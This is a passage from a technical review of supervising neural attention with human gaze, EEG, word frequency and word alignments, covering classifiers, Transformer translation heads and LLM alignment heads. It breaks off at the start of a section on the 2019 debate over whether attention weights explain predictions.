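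Fixation times also depend on neighbouring words. Kennedy, Pynte and colleagues (2012) found in *Frequency and predictability effects in the Dundee Corpus* that the frequency and predictability of a word just outside the centre of vision affected how long readers looked at the current one. A gaze-based training target therefore credits a word with some time that depends on its neighbour.

One way to deal with the shortage of recordings is to predict reading times for new text. Long, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *A Cognition Based Attention Model for Sentiment Analysis*, fitted a linear model to total reading times, using about a dozen text features such as a word's number of letters and number of dictionary senses. The model explained roughly 30% of the variance. They divided each word's predicted time by the total for its sentence and used the result as the attention weight instead of learning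 one. The human data affected the classifier only through the linear model's coefficients.

The results depended on which corpus the reading times came from. With GECO, a corpus of people reading an Agatha Christie novel, accuracy on three collections of reviews was 48.9%, 63.8% and 64.1%, compared with 48.7%, 63.1% and 63.1% for a network with learned attention. With Dundee, accuracy was below learned attention on all three. Long and colleagues suggest that GECO did better because it has more readers and is closer in genre to reviews. Since a fixed formula could match learned attention, these classifiers apparently did not need very precise weights.

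### Training attention on one text and classification on another

Barrett, Bingel and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence classification with human attention*, kept the attention learned and used gaze in an auxiliary loss. Their classifier is a bidirectional LSTM, a pair of recurrent networks that read the sentence in opposite directions and use gates to control what they carry forward. At each word i, the network combines the two states into a vector hᵢ. A small feed-forward network turns hᵢ into a score zᵢ, and the weights follow from the scores:

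sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ))

aᵢ = sᵢ / Σₖ sₖ

Two more layers then turn the sentence vector Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ into a number between 0 and 1 that indicates, for example, whether a tweet is abusive.

This normalisation comes from *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (Rei and Søgaard, 2018). Rei and Søgaard argued that the exponential in the softmax encourages attention to concentrate on a single word. That suits translation, but in error detection a sentence may contain several grammatical errors or none. The logistic function gives each word its own score between 0 and 1, and dividing by the sum only rescales the scores. Barrett and colleagues leave the logistic function out of their printed equations, but they probably used it, because they took their activation functions from Rei and Søgaard and some weights could be negative without it.

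The target tᵢ is the word's mean fixation duration, averaged over readers and rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each corpus. Barrett and colleagues chose this measure over gaze duration, total fixation duration and the number of fixations because it worked best. The whole objective is

L = Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)²

where y is the network's output for a sentence and ŷ is the correct label. The attention loss applies to the scores before the division by their sum. This makes sense because the targets for a sentence usually add up to much more than one, so weights that sum to one could not match them. But it also means that the loss constrains more than the weights. Scores of (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) give the same attention, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). If the target is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2), the second set has no loss and the first has a loss of 0.24, although the sentence vector is identical.

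The task labels and the gaze data come from different sentences, so each batch uses only one of the two terms of the objective. Before each batch, the program chooses at random whether to draw sentences from the task data or from the gaze corpora, Dundee and ZuCo. A task batch trains the classifier. A gaze batch passes through the same network, but only the attention loss counts. Barrett and colleagues tried fixed probabilities and a schedule in which the chance of a gaze batch in pass E over the data is 1/(E + 1), which falls from a half in the first pass to a tenth in the ninth. Chen and colleagues used the same idea in translation, with a decaying loss.

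The task texts need no gaze recordings because the network learns a function from hᵢ to an attention score, rather than storing weights for particular sentences. Gaze batches adjust the function's parameters on newspaper text, and the same function can then be applied to tweets. Barrett and colleagues used the whole Dundee corpus and the 700 ZuCo sentences that participants read normally, about 3,070 sentences in total.

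However, gaze is a much less specific target than a word alignment. The Dundee readers were reading the news, so their gaze contains no information about which words make a tweet abusive. The network can only learn general habits from it, such as giving little attention to articles and more to unusual nouns.

### How much of the gain word frequency explains

Learning a general habit of this kind may not require data from human readers, so Barrett and colleagues trained a third version of the network with the same loss and sentences but with targets computed from word frequencies. They took the negative logarithm of each word's frequency in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English text, and rescaled it so that "the" has a value near 0 and a very rare word has a value near 1.

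The tasks were to detect positive and negative sentiment, grammatical errors in learners' essays, and sexist or racist tweets. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of sentences that should have been flagged that the network did flag). Each score is an average over ten random initialisations.

| Test setting | No attention target | Word frequency | Gaze |
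|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment, text messages | 43.77 | 45.24 | 45.77 |
| Positive sentiment, text messages | 57.08 | 57.45 | 58.50 |
| Negative sentiment, tweets | 35.70 | 37.78 | 40.23 |
| Positive sentiment, tweets | 63.63 | 64.78 | 64.96 |
| Grammatical errors | 83.84 | 83.89 | 84.28 |
| Abusive tweets, smaller set | 68.29 | 68.54 | 69.30 |
| Abusive tweets, larger set | 74.16 | 75.48 | 75.61 |
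| Mean | 60.92 | 61.88 | 62.67 |

Gaze had the highest F1 in every setting. On average it gained 1.75 points over the unsupervised network, while word frequency alone gained 0.96, or 55% as much. At most, then, the other 0.79 points in this experiment are due to something in gaze beyond word frequency. Nearly half of that difference comes from one setting, negative sentiment in tweets. Without that setting, the advantage of gaze over frequency averages 0.51 points.

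Barrett and colleagues read the success of the frequency target as further evidence that human attention helps, since frequency is a proxy for it. It is at least as reasonable to conclude that gaze data helps because it is a proxy for frequency. If frequency supplies most of the benefit, eye tracking was mostly a more expensive way to get information that free frequency lists provide for the whole vocabulary. The attention weights fit this account. Barrett and colleagues observed that the unsupervised networks attended to function words more than the gaze-trained ones did, and a frequency target also discourages attention to function words.

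Several other properties of gaze could explain the remaining 0.79 points. Fixation times also reflect word length and predictability, whereas the frequency target gives a word the same value wherever it occurs. Gaze values have a different spread from frequency values, which alone could affect how strongly the loss regularises the network. A word-length target, or a random target with the same spread as the gaze values, would have helped to separate these possibilities, but researchers ran random-target controls only later, with pre-trained models.

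The gains are also less certain than seven consistent results suggest. The networks tested on text messages were the ones trained on tweets, so the table covers five training tasks rather than seven. Barrett and colleagues report that the gains over both no supervision and frequency are significant at the 1% level, but they tested this on a single initialisation and do not report how much scores varied across the ten initialisations. On the larger set of abusive tweets, the advantage over frequency is 0.13 points on 1,403 tweets, so it depends on how very few tweets were classified.

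Tuning may also have favoured the supervised networks. Barrett and colleagues searched over three learning rates, five values of λ and five sampling schedules for each task. An unsupervised network has no λ or sampling schedule, so the search effectively covered three settings for it and 75 for a supervised network. The comparison between gaze and frequency does not have this problem.

Hollenstein, Barrett and Beinborn (2020), in *Towards best practices for leveraging human language processing signals*, later recommended word frequency as a standard baseline for eye-tracking experiments. In their review of the field, they described the improvements from human signals as "often modest".

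### Recall and attention patterns

Barrett and colleagues attribute most of the improvement outside negative sentiment to recall. On grammatical errors, recall rose from 89.3% to 90.3% while precision stayed at 79.0%. On the larger set of abusive tweets, recall rose by 2.2 points and precision by 0.7. For negative sentiment, both rose by at least 1.5 points. Averaged over all seven settings, gaze raised recall by 1.9 points and precision by 1.25. The part of the gain specific to human gaze was entirely in recall, since gaze raised recall by 0.7 points and lowered precision by 0.2 compared with the frequency target.

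Barrett and colleagues take the rise in recall as a sign of regularisation. A network without attention supervision may learn to rely on a few striking words that happened to mark abuse in the training data, and then miss abusive tweets that lack them. Spreading attention over more of the sentence would catch more of these tweets. A simpler explanation is that supervision made some networks more likely to give a positive answer. Without it, the detector of negative tweets found only 27% of them, with a precision of 57%, and when recall is that low, almost any shift towards flagging more sentences raises F1. Lowering the threshold for a positive answer might have achieved some of the same improvement, but Barrett and colleagues do not report trying it.

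The evidence on attention patterns comes from one sentence, a sexist tweet about "double standards", in which bold type marks the words that each of six networks gave above-average weight. Barrett and colleagues call it "a single, cherry-picked example", though they found it representative when they looked through the data. The unsupervised networks attended to one or two continuous stretches of text, while the gaze-trained ones attended to words scattered over the sentence. The patterns also differed by task, with the abuse detector giving weight to "BUT", which introduces the hostile part of the tweet, and the error detector to "standards", which does not agree with the preceding article "a".

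These differences suggest that the task loss still shaped the attention, as expected if the gaze target is only a mild constraint. They are weak evidence that attention became more informative, because the gaze-trained networks highlighted more places and a reader can find a reason for almost any highlighted word.

The same data allowed a better test, because an expert had marked every wrong word in the learners' essays. Rei and Søgaard had already used these marks to score the attention of a nearly identical network that was never trained on them. Its attention found errors with a word-level F1 of 28.3, compared with 34.8 for a network trained on the marks. Repeating this measurement on networks trained with and without gaze data would have shown whether gaze supervision moved attention towards the errors. This would still have measured plausibility rather than faithfulness, which researchers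 test by changing or erasing words and observing the output.

### Brain activity in the same loss

Muttenthaler, Hollenstein and Barrett (2020) reused this network in *Human brain activity for machine attention*, with targets from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The ZuCo recordings include EEG for each word, taken while the reader's eyes were on it. The 105 electrodes and several frequency bands give thousands of values per word, but the attention loss uses only one. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept the electrodes that best distinguished ordinary reading from the search for relations, took the highest value among them, and divided it by the maximum for the sentence and then by two. They produced 14 versions of the target, which differed in the reading task, the frequency band and the number of electrodes.

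They tested these targets on three new tasks, alongside the gaze and frequency targets for comparison. Two tasks involved detecting a relation between things named in a sentence, and the third involved detecting sentences that contain names of people, places or organisations. The scores are F1, averaged over five initialisations.

| Attention target | Relations, SemEval data | Relations, Wikipedia | Names |
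|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 54.7 | 74.7 |
| Word frequency | 66.5 | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| Gaze | 68.6 | 58.8 | 77.3 |
| EEG, average of 14 versions | 70.2 | 55.0 | 77.3 |
| EEG, best version | 71.3 | 60.7 | 77.6 |

The best EEG version beat every other target on each task, and Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that brain signals can improve machine attention. But a different version was best each time, and picking the highest of 14 scores favours EEG even if the differences are noise. The average EEG version did slightly worse than no supervision on the SemEval data and barely better on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia scores are especially unstable because the test set has only 354 sentences. If a tenth of them contain the relation, as in the training data, a single sentence changes recall by about three points. In favour of EEG, the model had only 300 or 407 sentences of it to learn from, less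 than a tenth as many as for the other targets by Muttenthaler and colleagues' count.

The replication weakens the case for gaze as a training target. Word frequency worked better than gaze on two of the three tasks, and on the third both scored lower than the model trained without a target. Averaged over the tasks, frequency and gaze scored nearly the same, 68.3 and 68.2, against 66.7 without a target. The choice of tasks probably helped frequency, because names are mostly rare words. On the name task, however, all 16 supervised versions scored between 77.1 and 77.7, whether the target came from eye-tracking data, brain data or a word list. Such different sources should have produced more varied results if the content of the target mattered much on that task.

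### A gaze predictor inside the network

In *Improving Natural Language Processing Tasks with Human Gaze-Guided Neural Attention*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) returned to predicting gaze for new text, using a neural network instead of a linear formula. Their text saliency model predicts each word's share of fixation time in a sentence. It has a bidirectional LSTM followed by four Transformer layers.

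To get enough training data, Sood and colleagues used E-Z Reader, a simulator based on psychological theory, to generate fixation times for more than ten million sentences from news articles. E-Z Reader assumes that readers attend to one word at a time and that the progress of word recognition determines when the eyes move on. Sood and colleagues trained the saliency model on the simulated times and then on human recordings from two corpora, GECO and the smaller Provo.

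The model's predictions correlated with human gaze at 0.99 on Dundee, a corpus it had not seen in training. This correlation compares averages for each part of speech, such as nouns or prepositions, so a model could achieve it without distinguishing one noun from another. Training on simulated data alone gave a correlation of −0.68, and training on human data alone also gave 0.99. The simulator helped most on the small Provo corpus, where it nearly halved the divergence between predicted and recorded gaze.

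The predictions enter the attention layer by multiplication. If eⱼ is the ordinary attention score of input word j and uⱼ its predicted share of gaze, the weight is

aⱼ = exp(uⱼeⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖeₖ)

Because uⱼ lies between 0 and 1, it pulls each score towards zero, which can raise a word's attention as well as lower it. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 2 and −2 and gaze shares of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Ordinary attention would be about (0.50, 0.50, 0.01). The products are 1.2, 0.2 and −0.6, and the new attention is about (0.65, 0.24, 0.11). The first word now gets more attention than the second, as intended, but the third also gains because its negative score has moved closer to zero. Multiplication therefore tends to flatten attention unless the network learns larger scores to compensate. In the examples Sood and colleagues show, the gaze-guided network's attention was more spread out.

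In this design, the saliency model remains part of the finished network and runs on every new sentence, whereas Barrett and colleagues' method uses gaze only in an auxiliary loss during training. However, no loss term keeps the saliency model's predictions close to human gaze during training on the task. Gradients from the task loss can change the model freely, so the human gaze data provides only a starting point.

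Sood and colleagues tested the method on two tasks without gaze recordings: paraphrasing questions from Quora and shortening news sentences by deleting words. For paraphrasing, they trained networks on 50,000 or 100,000 pairs and scored the output with BLEU. They scored the deletions with F1.

| Version of the network | BLEU, 50,000 pairs | BLEU, 100,000 pairs | F1, deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, no saliency model | 24.62 | 27.81 | 83.4 |
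| Saliency model with random starting values | 25.26 | 27.11 | 83.7 |
| Saliency model trained on gaze, then frozen | 25.73 | 28.26 | 83.9 |
| Saliency model trained on gaze, then adapted | 26.24 | 28.82 | 85.0 |

In their abstract, Sood and colleagues emphasise an improvement of more than ten BLEU points over the best earlier paraphrasing system, which scored 17.9 with 100,000 pairs. Their network with ordinary attention already scored 27.8, so 9.9 of the 10.9 points do not come from gaze. On deletions, the full network scored 85.0, close to the best earlier system's 85.1.

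The randomly initialised version is the fairest comparison, because it has the same number of parameters as the full network. Compared with that version, training the saliency model on simulated and human gaze added 1.0 and 1.7 BLEU points and 1.3 points of F1. Sood and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant. Part of the gain could come from pre-training in general, since the saliency model had already processed millions of news sentences and the deletion task also uses news. A version trained to predict word frequency on the same sentences would have tested this. Gains of this size were also possible without using gaze in the attention layer. In 2016, Klerke, Goldberg and Søgaard trained a sentence-shortening network to predict gaze as a second output, and *A Survey on Using Gaze Behaviour for Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports an improvement of 1.2 points.

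The frozen version, whose predictions stayed as close to human gaze as the initial training had brought them, did worse than the adapted one on every test. On deletions, it gained only 0.5 of the 1.6 points that separate the full network from ordinary attention. After adaptation, the saliency model concentrated on a few words for paraphrasing, such as "travel" in a question where the correct paraphrase has "visit", but stayed spread over the sentence for deletions. When Sood and colleagues swapped the adapted saliency models between the two tasks, scores fell on both. With 50,000 pairs, the paraphrasing network then did worse than it had with no saliency model.

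## Supervising one attention head of a Transformer translation model, from 2018

A recurrent system has a single attention matrix, so an alignment loss could be applied to it directly, but the base Transformer has 48, one for each cross-attention head. Training all of them to match the same alignment links would leave the decoder few ways to attend to other source words, and the architecture doesn't make any one head the obvious choice for learning alignments.

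Averaging the heads does not produce a usable matrix. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, got an alignment error rate (AER) of 66.5% this way on German-English parliamentary debates. In the sentence they plotted, most of the average weight fell on the final punctuation mark. Garg and colleagues averaged within each decoder layer instead. On the same language pair, the AER was 90% to 95% for the first three layers, 41.2% for the fourth, 32.6% for the fifth and 56.3% for the sixth. The fifth layer also had the lowest AER for Romanian-English and English-French. Garg and colleagues suggest that the last layer builds its own representation from the source information that the fifth retrieves.

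### An extra head for the alignment

Alkhouli, Bretschner and Ney (2018), in *On The Alignment Problem In Multi-Head Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation*, added an extra attention head and kept the existing heads unchanged. The extra head takes its weights from an external alignment instead of computing them. It gives the aligned source word a weight of 1 and all other words 0, so it passes that word's encoder vector straight to the decoder. The alignment is an input rather than the target of an auxiliary loss, so the system also needs it to translate new sentences. A second network supplies it by predicting how far to jump in the source from the previously aligned word. Both networks were trained on GIZA++ alignments.

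Training this system from scratch gave poor results. Alkhouli and colleagues suspected that the network relied too heavily on the extra head early in training and left the other heads useless. They instead trained an ordinary Transformer until it stopped improving, then added the extra head.

BLEU barely changed, rising from 27.9 to 28.1 on English-Romanian news and from 22.5 to 22.7 on Chinese-English forum posts. Perplexity on the development set fell much more, from 6.2 to 5.0 and from 6.0 to 4.7 respectively. The perplexities probably overstate the system's quality, because the network is given the source word to translate next, which makes the next target word much easier to predict. In real translation, the system must also predict the source word's position.

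The extra head was more useful for enforcing a dictionary. At each step, Alkhouli and colleagues added up the attention weights of all the heads and took the source word with the highest total. If the dictionary had an entry for that word, the system had to output the listed translation. On the English-Romanian development set, the dictionary raised BLEU by 2.4 points for the ordinary Transformer and by 3.8 for the one with the alignment head. On Chinese-English, the gains were 1.3 and 2.2. The dictionary entries came from the reference translations, so a real dictionary would help less, but both systems had this advantage. Their gains differ because of how often the source word with the highest total was the right one.

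### Training one head in four steps

Garg and colleagues returned to the auxiliary loss. Their method needs no statistical aligner, although it can use one.

The researchers first train an ordinary Transformer in each translation direction and link every target word to the source word with the highest average attention weight in the fifth layer. They then merge the links from both directions to produce the labels. On their largest data set, 94.2% of the merged links were correct, but these links covered only 29.6% of those annotators had marked. This trade-off is reasonable for training because the loss ignores unlabeled words, while wrong labels teach the network mistakes.

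They then train a new network with the translation loss and a cross-entropy loss on one head in the fifth layer. They chose the head arbitrarily, since the heads within a layer are interchangeable before training. The other heads are not directly supervised, and the network can use the supervised head's output or largely ignore it. The best value of λ was 0.05, far below the 0.3 and 1 that Liu and colleagues had used in recurrent networks.

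The third step addresses the old problem that the decoder computes its attention before it has generated the next word. Garg and colleagues run the decoder twice on each training sentence. In the first pass, the usual mask hides later words, and the network computes the translation loss. In the second pass, they remove the mask so that the supervised head can use the whole target sentence while it learns the alignment. Both passes use the same parameters. The second pass produces the weights that align well, and these may differ from the weights the same head computes during translation.

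An optional last step replaces the network's own labels with alignments from GIZA++. The table shows the results of each step for German-to-English translation, with a large Transformer trained on 5.2 million sentence pairs.

| System | AER | Precision | Recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, fifth-layer average or its equivalent | 66.8 | 32.0 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| Loss on one head, own labels | 31.1 | 67.2 | 70.7 | 33.1 |
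| The same, with the second decoder pass | 21.2 | 76.9 | 80.9 | 33.2 |
| The same, with GIZA++ labels | 17.5 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 33.1 |
| GIZA++ itself | 19.0 | 89.1 | 74.2 | – |

The supervised head had a lower alignment error rate than the aligner that produced its training alignments. The gain came entirely from recall, while precision fell by almost nine points. Some of the extra links depend on context. In one sentence, the head linked "them" to "Voraussetzungen" ("criteria"), the noun the pronoun referred to, but GIZA++ did not. Garg and colleagues speculate that an aligner based on counting which words occur together cannot easily find such links.

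### Better alignments, unchanged translations

In the experiment by Garg and colleagues, AER fell by 49 points and BLEU did not change. From English to German, AER fell from 66.5% to 19.8% and BLEU went from 28.7 to 28.8. A large improvement in alignment can therefore leave translation quality unchanged, at least as measured by BLEU. This differs from the 2016 claim by Liu and colleagues that supervision improves alignment, "which consequently leads to better translation performance".

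In the English-German run with ordinary training, attention was closest to the hand alignments in the fifth pass over the data, with an AER of 42.7%. Further training on translation moved it away from them, which also suggests that good translation does not require attention to resemble a word alignment.

The loss acted on only one of the large model's 96 cross-attention heads, so the result does not prove that alignments cannot help a Transformer. In the version with a second decoder pass, the loss did not act directly on the weights used in translation, though the simpler single-pass version also left BLEU at 33.1. The amount of data may matter too, since the recurrent networks had gained most from supervision when they had little data. But Alkhouli and colleagues gained only 0.2 points with 604,000 English-Romanian sentence pairs, while guided alignment added around two points in the 2016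 eBay experiment with about as many pairs. The stronger baseline is probably a large part of the explanation.

The purpose of supervision therefore shifted toward producing better alignments. A translated web page needs its links and bold type in the right places, but training data rarely contains such markup. The usual solution is to translate the plain text and use word alignments to transfer the markup. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2020) call this the most important current application of alignments in *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++*. Alignments can also help companies get their own terminology into the output. Garg and colleagues write that users who can see the alignment may trust a translation more and may notice when the system has skipped something. For all of these uses, a lower AER is valuable even if the translations do not improve, as long as they do not get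 worse.

### Good alignments without a statistical aligner

Relying on a program from around 2000 to produce alignments is unattractive when the alignments themselves are the goal. Both papers by Zenkel and colleagues freeze the translation network and train a small extra layer on top of its decoder, so the alignment component cannot affect the translations.

In the 2019 version, the extra layer must predict the next target word using only a weighted sum of source vectors. An ordinary decoder layer can also use the target words already generated, through connections that bypass the attention. Without those connections, the extra layer has to attend to source words that indicate the target word. This method uses no alignment labels, and it lowered the German-English alignment error rate (AER) from 66.5% to 31.5%.

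When aligning an existing translation, the target word is already known, so Zenkel and colleagues then treated the attention weights as adjustable numbers and changed them by gradient descent to make that word more probable. Three steps reduced AER to 26.6%, and merging both directions gave 21.2%, about level with GIZA++. The starting weights were crucial. When they were random, AER was 65.9%, and different random starts led to different alignments. Adjusting attention to favour the right target word is evidently not enough to find the matching source word.

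The 2020 version adds a preference for contiguous links, which the older aligners also had. For each target word, the contiguity loss is the negative logarithm of half the weight in the heaviest two-by-two square of the attention matrix, which covers two neighbouring source words and two neighbouring target words. The loss is zero if both target words put their full weight on one of the two source words, since the square then contains 2, and 0.69 if only one of them does and the square contains 1. With this loss in training, AER fell from 34.2% to 27.8% before any adjustment of the weights.

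A further change adjusted a single attention matrix to predict the target sentence from the source and the source from the target at once. This gave an AER of 17.9%, compared with 19.6% for the usual way of merging two separate alignments. Finally, using these alignments as labels for a guided alignment loss like that of Garg and colleagues lowered AER to 16.3%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, found a much simpler improvement. At each step, a decoder takes the last word it produced as input and produces the next one. Earlier researchers had read a word's alignment from the step that produces it, when the word is still unknown. Chen, Liu and colleagues read it one step later, when the word is the input. To align "believe" in "we believe that", they use the attention weights computed just before the decoder produces "that".

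This change requires no training, and it lowered the German-to-English AER of an ordinary Transformer from 33.3% to 20.9%. The best layer was now the third instead of the fifth. They chose it by checking which layers agreed most between networks trained in opposite directions, whereas the fifth had been chosen using the hand-aligned test sentences. Much of the poor alignment researchers had seen in Transformers thus came from looking at the wrong step and layer. However, the later step has a drawback for interpretation, because its weights help choose the following word rather than the word they align.

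Chen, Liu and colleagues also used these alignments as labels to train a small module that adds 1.4% to the number of parameters. They used the same cross-entropy loss and kept the translation network frozen. The table compares alignment error rate (AER) after merging the alignments from both directions. GIZA++ has a range of scores because each group ran it with slightly different settings.

| Method | German-English | French-English | Romanian-English |
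|---|---|---|---|
| GIZA++ | 17.8 to 18.9 | 5.5 to 6.1 | 26.0 to 27.0 |
| Garg and colleagues, own labels | 20.2 | 7.7 | 26.0 |
| Garg and colleagues, GIZA++ labels | 16.0 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| Zenkel and colleagues (2019) | 21.2 | 10.0 | 27.6 |
| Zenkel and colleagues (2020) | 16.3 | 5.0 | 23.4 |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues, no training | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues, trained module | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.2 |

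When Chen, Liu and colleagues repeated the dictionary experiment from German to English, BLEU was 32.3 without a dictionary. With the dictionary, it rose to 33.7 using alignments read in the old way, 34.3 using those read one step later and 34.8 using the trained module. In this experiment, better alignments improved translation through a rule that replaces words in the output, not through the attention mechanism.

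### Pronouns and language labels

Word alignments contain little information that a Transformer does not already learn from translating. Supervision might help more if the target contained information the network fails to learn. English "it" becomes "il" or "elle" in French, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to, which is often in an earlier sentence. For *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (2021), Yin, Fernandes and colleagues asked 20 professional translators to choose between two French versions of such sentences and to highlight the words that helped them decide. The resulting data set, SCAT (Supporting Context for Ambiguous Translations), has about 14,000 examples.

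The translators chose correctly 78.4% of the time without context and 95.9% of the time with the five previous sentences in both languages. They relied most on the French context, where the gender is visible. Their highlights overlapped only moderately, with an average F1 of 0.52 between pairs of translators, so the target is noisy.

Yin and colleagues trained a Transformer on 16 million subtitles, each with the five sentences before it. They drew a fifth of the batches from SCAT and, for these, added to the loss the KL divergence between the highlighted words and the pronoun's attention weights. They used this term from the start for one model, and first trained another to translate without it.

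The model supervised from the start improved slightly in BLEU, from 33.5 to 33.9, and its F1 on ambiguous pronouns rose from 0.36 to 0.42. The pre-trained model reached an F1 of 0.48 on pronouns, but its BLEU fell to 32.3. On other words in the same sentences, all three models scored 0.44. Neither supervised model was significantly better at choosing between the senses of ambiguous words, a task for which translators need different clues.

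Yin and colleagues also tested whether the models depended on the highlighted words. They hid parts of the context and measured how often a model preferred the correct pronoun to the wrong one. Guessing would score 50% on this test.

| Model | Full context | Highlighted words hidden | Random words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention loss | 82.5 | 75.1 | 76.0 |
| Attention loss from the start | 84.4 | 69.4 | 77.0 |
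| Attention loss after pre-training | 86.7 | 55.0 | 80.4 |

For the unsupervised model, hiding the translators' words hurt about as much as hiding random ones. The pre-trained model with the attention loss was close to guessing without them, so its training had changed which words it used, not only where it attended. It is less certain that the attention loss caused this change, because the supervised models also had extra training on thousands of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and the main comparison has no model trained on these sentences without the attention loss. A control model trained to attend to random context words would also have been informative.

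*Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) supports the idea that such relations are worth supervising, since fine-tuning heads to attend to them improved the models. Some heads attended to the noun a pronoun refers to without affecting the model's choice of pronoun. Others did not attend to it much, although the model did better when they were made to. The choice of head may therefore matter more for pronouns than it did for Garg and colleagues' alignments.

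Supervision also helped with zero-shot translation, in which a multilingual system trained only on pairs that include English translates directly between two other languages, such as German and French. A label in the input indicates the target language, but such systems sometimes produce the wrong language anyway. Raganato, Vázquez and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Word Alignment Supervision for Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained one cross-attention head to focus on both the aligned word and the language label. The systems produced the wrong language less often, and zero-shot translation improved overall. As with the pronouns, supervision directed attention to a part of the input that the network had been underusing.

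### Large language models

Most large language models have no encoder or cross-attention. They process the instructions, source sentence and translation so far as one sequence, and self-attention spreads its weights over all of it. *Salute the Classic* (2024) reports an attempt to read alignments from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for translation. Averaged over all 32 layers, the attention of nearly every English word went to the same German token, "in", and the paper concludes that attention weights do not explicitly provide word alignments.

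As in the Transformer, the average across heads hid the ones that align words. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes "source heads" that focus on the source text and specialise in matching words across languages. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise found that some heads map source tokens to target tokens during translation.

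Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, use such heads in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. Their translation model is Gemma-4 E4B, a small open model from Google. They used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to align the words of some translated sentences, then scored each of Gemma's 336 heads by how often its highest weight on the source fell on the aligned word. They kept the best eight heads for each language pair. On held-out sentences translated from English to German, these eight together identified the right source word for 90.4% of aligned tokens, compared with 68.5% for all the heads together. For Chinese and Italian, the best eight reached 93.5% and 91.9%.

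The system uses the heads to decide when to wait. It drafts a few words of translation and keeps them up to the point where the attention falls on a source word that the speaker has not finished. The alignments do not need to be perfect. In an English-to-German comparison, using all 336 heads gave a slightly higher quality score than using the best eight (0.885 against 0.879), but added a tenth of a second of delay, not counting computing time.

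Fuxa and Macháček used word alignments to select heads, not to train them. Selecting heads takes much less computation than training a large model with an added attention loss, and for common language pairs it works well enough that an alignment loss would add little. Attention supervision seems more promising where ordinary training leaves useful information unused, as it did with the pronouns, though those results come from much smaller models.

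## The dispute over whether attention explains a prediction, from 2019

Yin and colleagues hid parts of the context from their translation models to see whether the models depended on the words they attended to. Many researchers skipped this step and presented a text's high-attention words, shaded, as the reason for the prediction. In 2019, three pairs of researchers tested this practice on text classifiers with unsupervised attention.

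### Two tests of attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace trained networks to classify reviews, news and hospital records, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most were bidirectional LSTMs with one layer of attention, much like the one Barrett and colleagues trained on gaze.

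For the first test, they computed the gradient of the output with respect to each word, holding the attention weights fixed. They also deleted each word in turn and measured how much the output changed. They compared the resulting word rankings with the ranking by attention using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs.

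The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. Between attention and deletion it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. The τ between gradients and deletion was higher, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletion is the ground truth about a network, and that the many irrelevant words in a text add noise to τ. But noise cannot easily explain why τ between attention and gradients was higher, at 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler network that processes each word separately. They suspect that the LSTM lowers τ by mixing information from the whole text into each word's vector.

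For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two sets of weights from their midpoint, which cannot exceed 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to this limit. In one negative film review, the network attended mostly to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the output at 0.01, and shuffling typically changed it by 0.006.

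Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, since changing the attention usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such a record are enough to determine the diagnosis.

### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They asked only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of what those vectors contain. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The classifiers assigned topics to questions or star ratings to reviews.

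Removing the vector with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in networks that attend to whole sentences, removing it left the decision unchanged for about 86% to 91% of texts. Some of these cases don't count against attention as an explanation, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic.

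Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention needed fewer than a random order but often more than ranking by gradients. In ten of the 16 networks whose encoders mix neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. The comparison puts attention at some disadvantage because attention weights are never negative, so unlike gradients they cannot separate a vector that supports the decision from one that counts against it. Serrano and Smith accept that a looser definition of importance, covering influence on any class, might favour attention more.

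The encoder again made a large difference. Without one, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and far fewer removals were needed to change the decision. Models with a recurrent encoder often kept the same decision until a large share of the text was removed. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words over many positions.

### The reply

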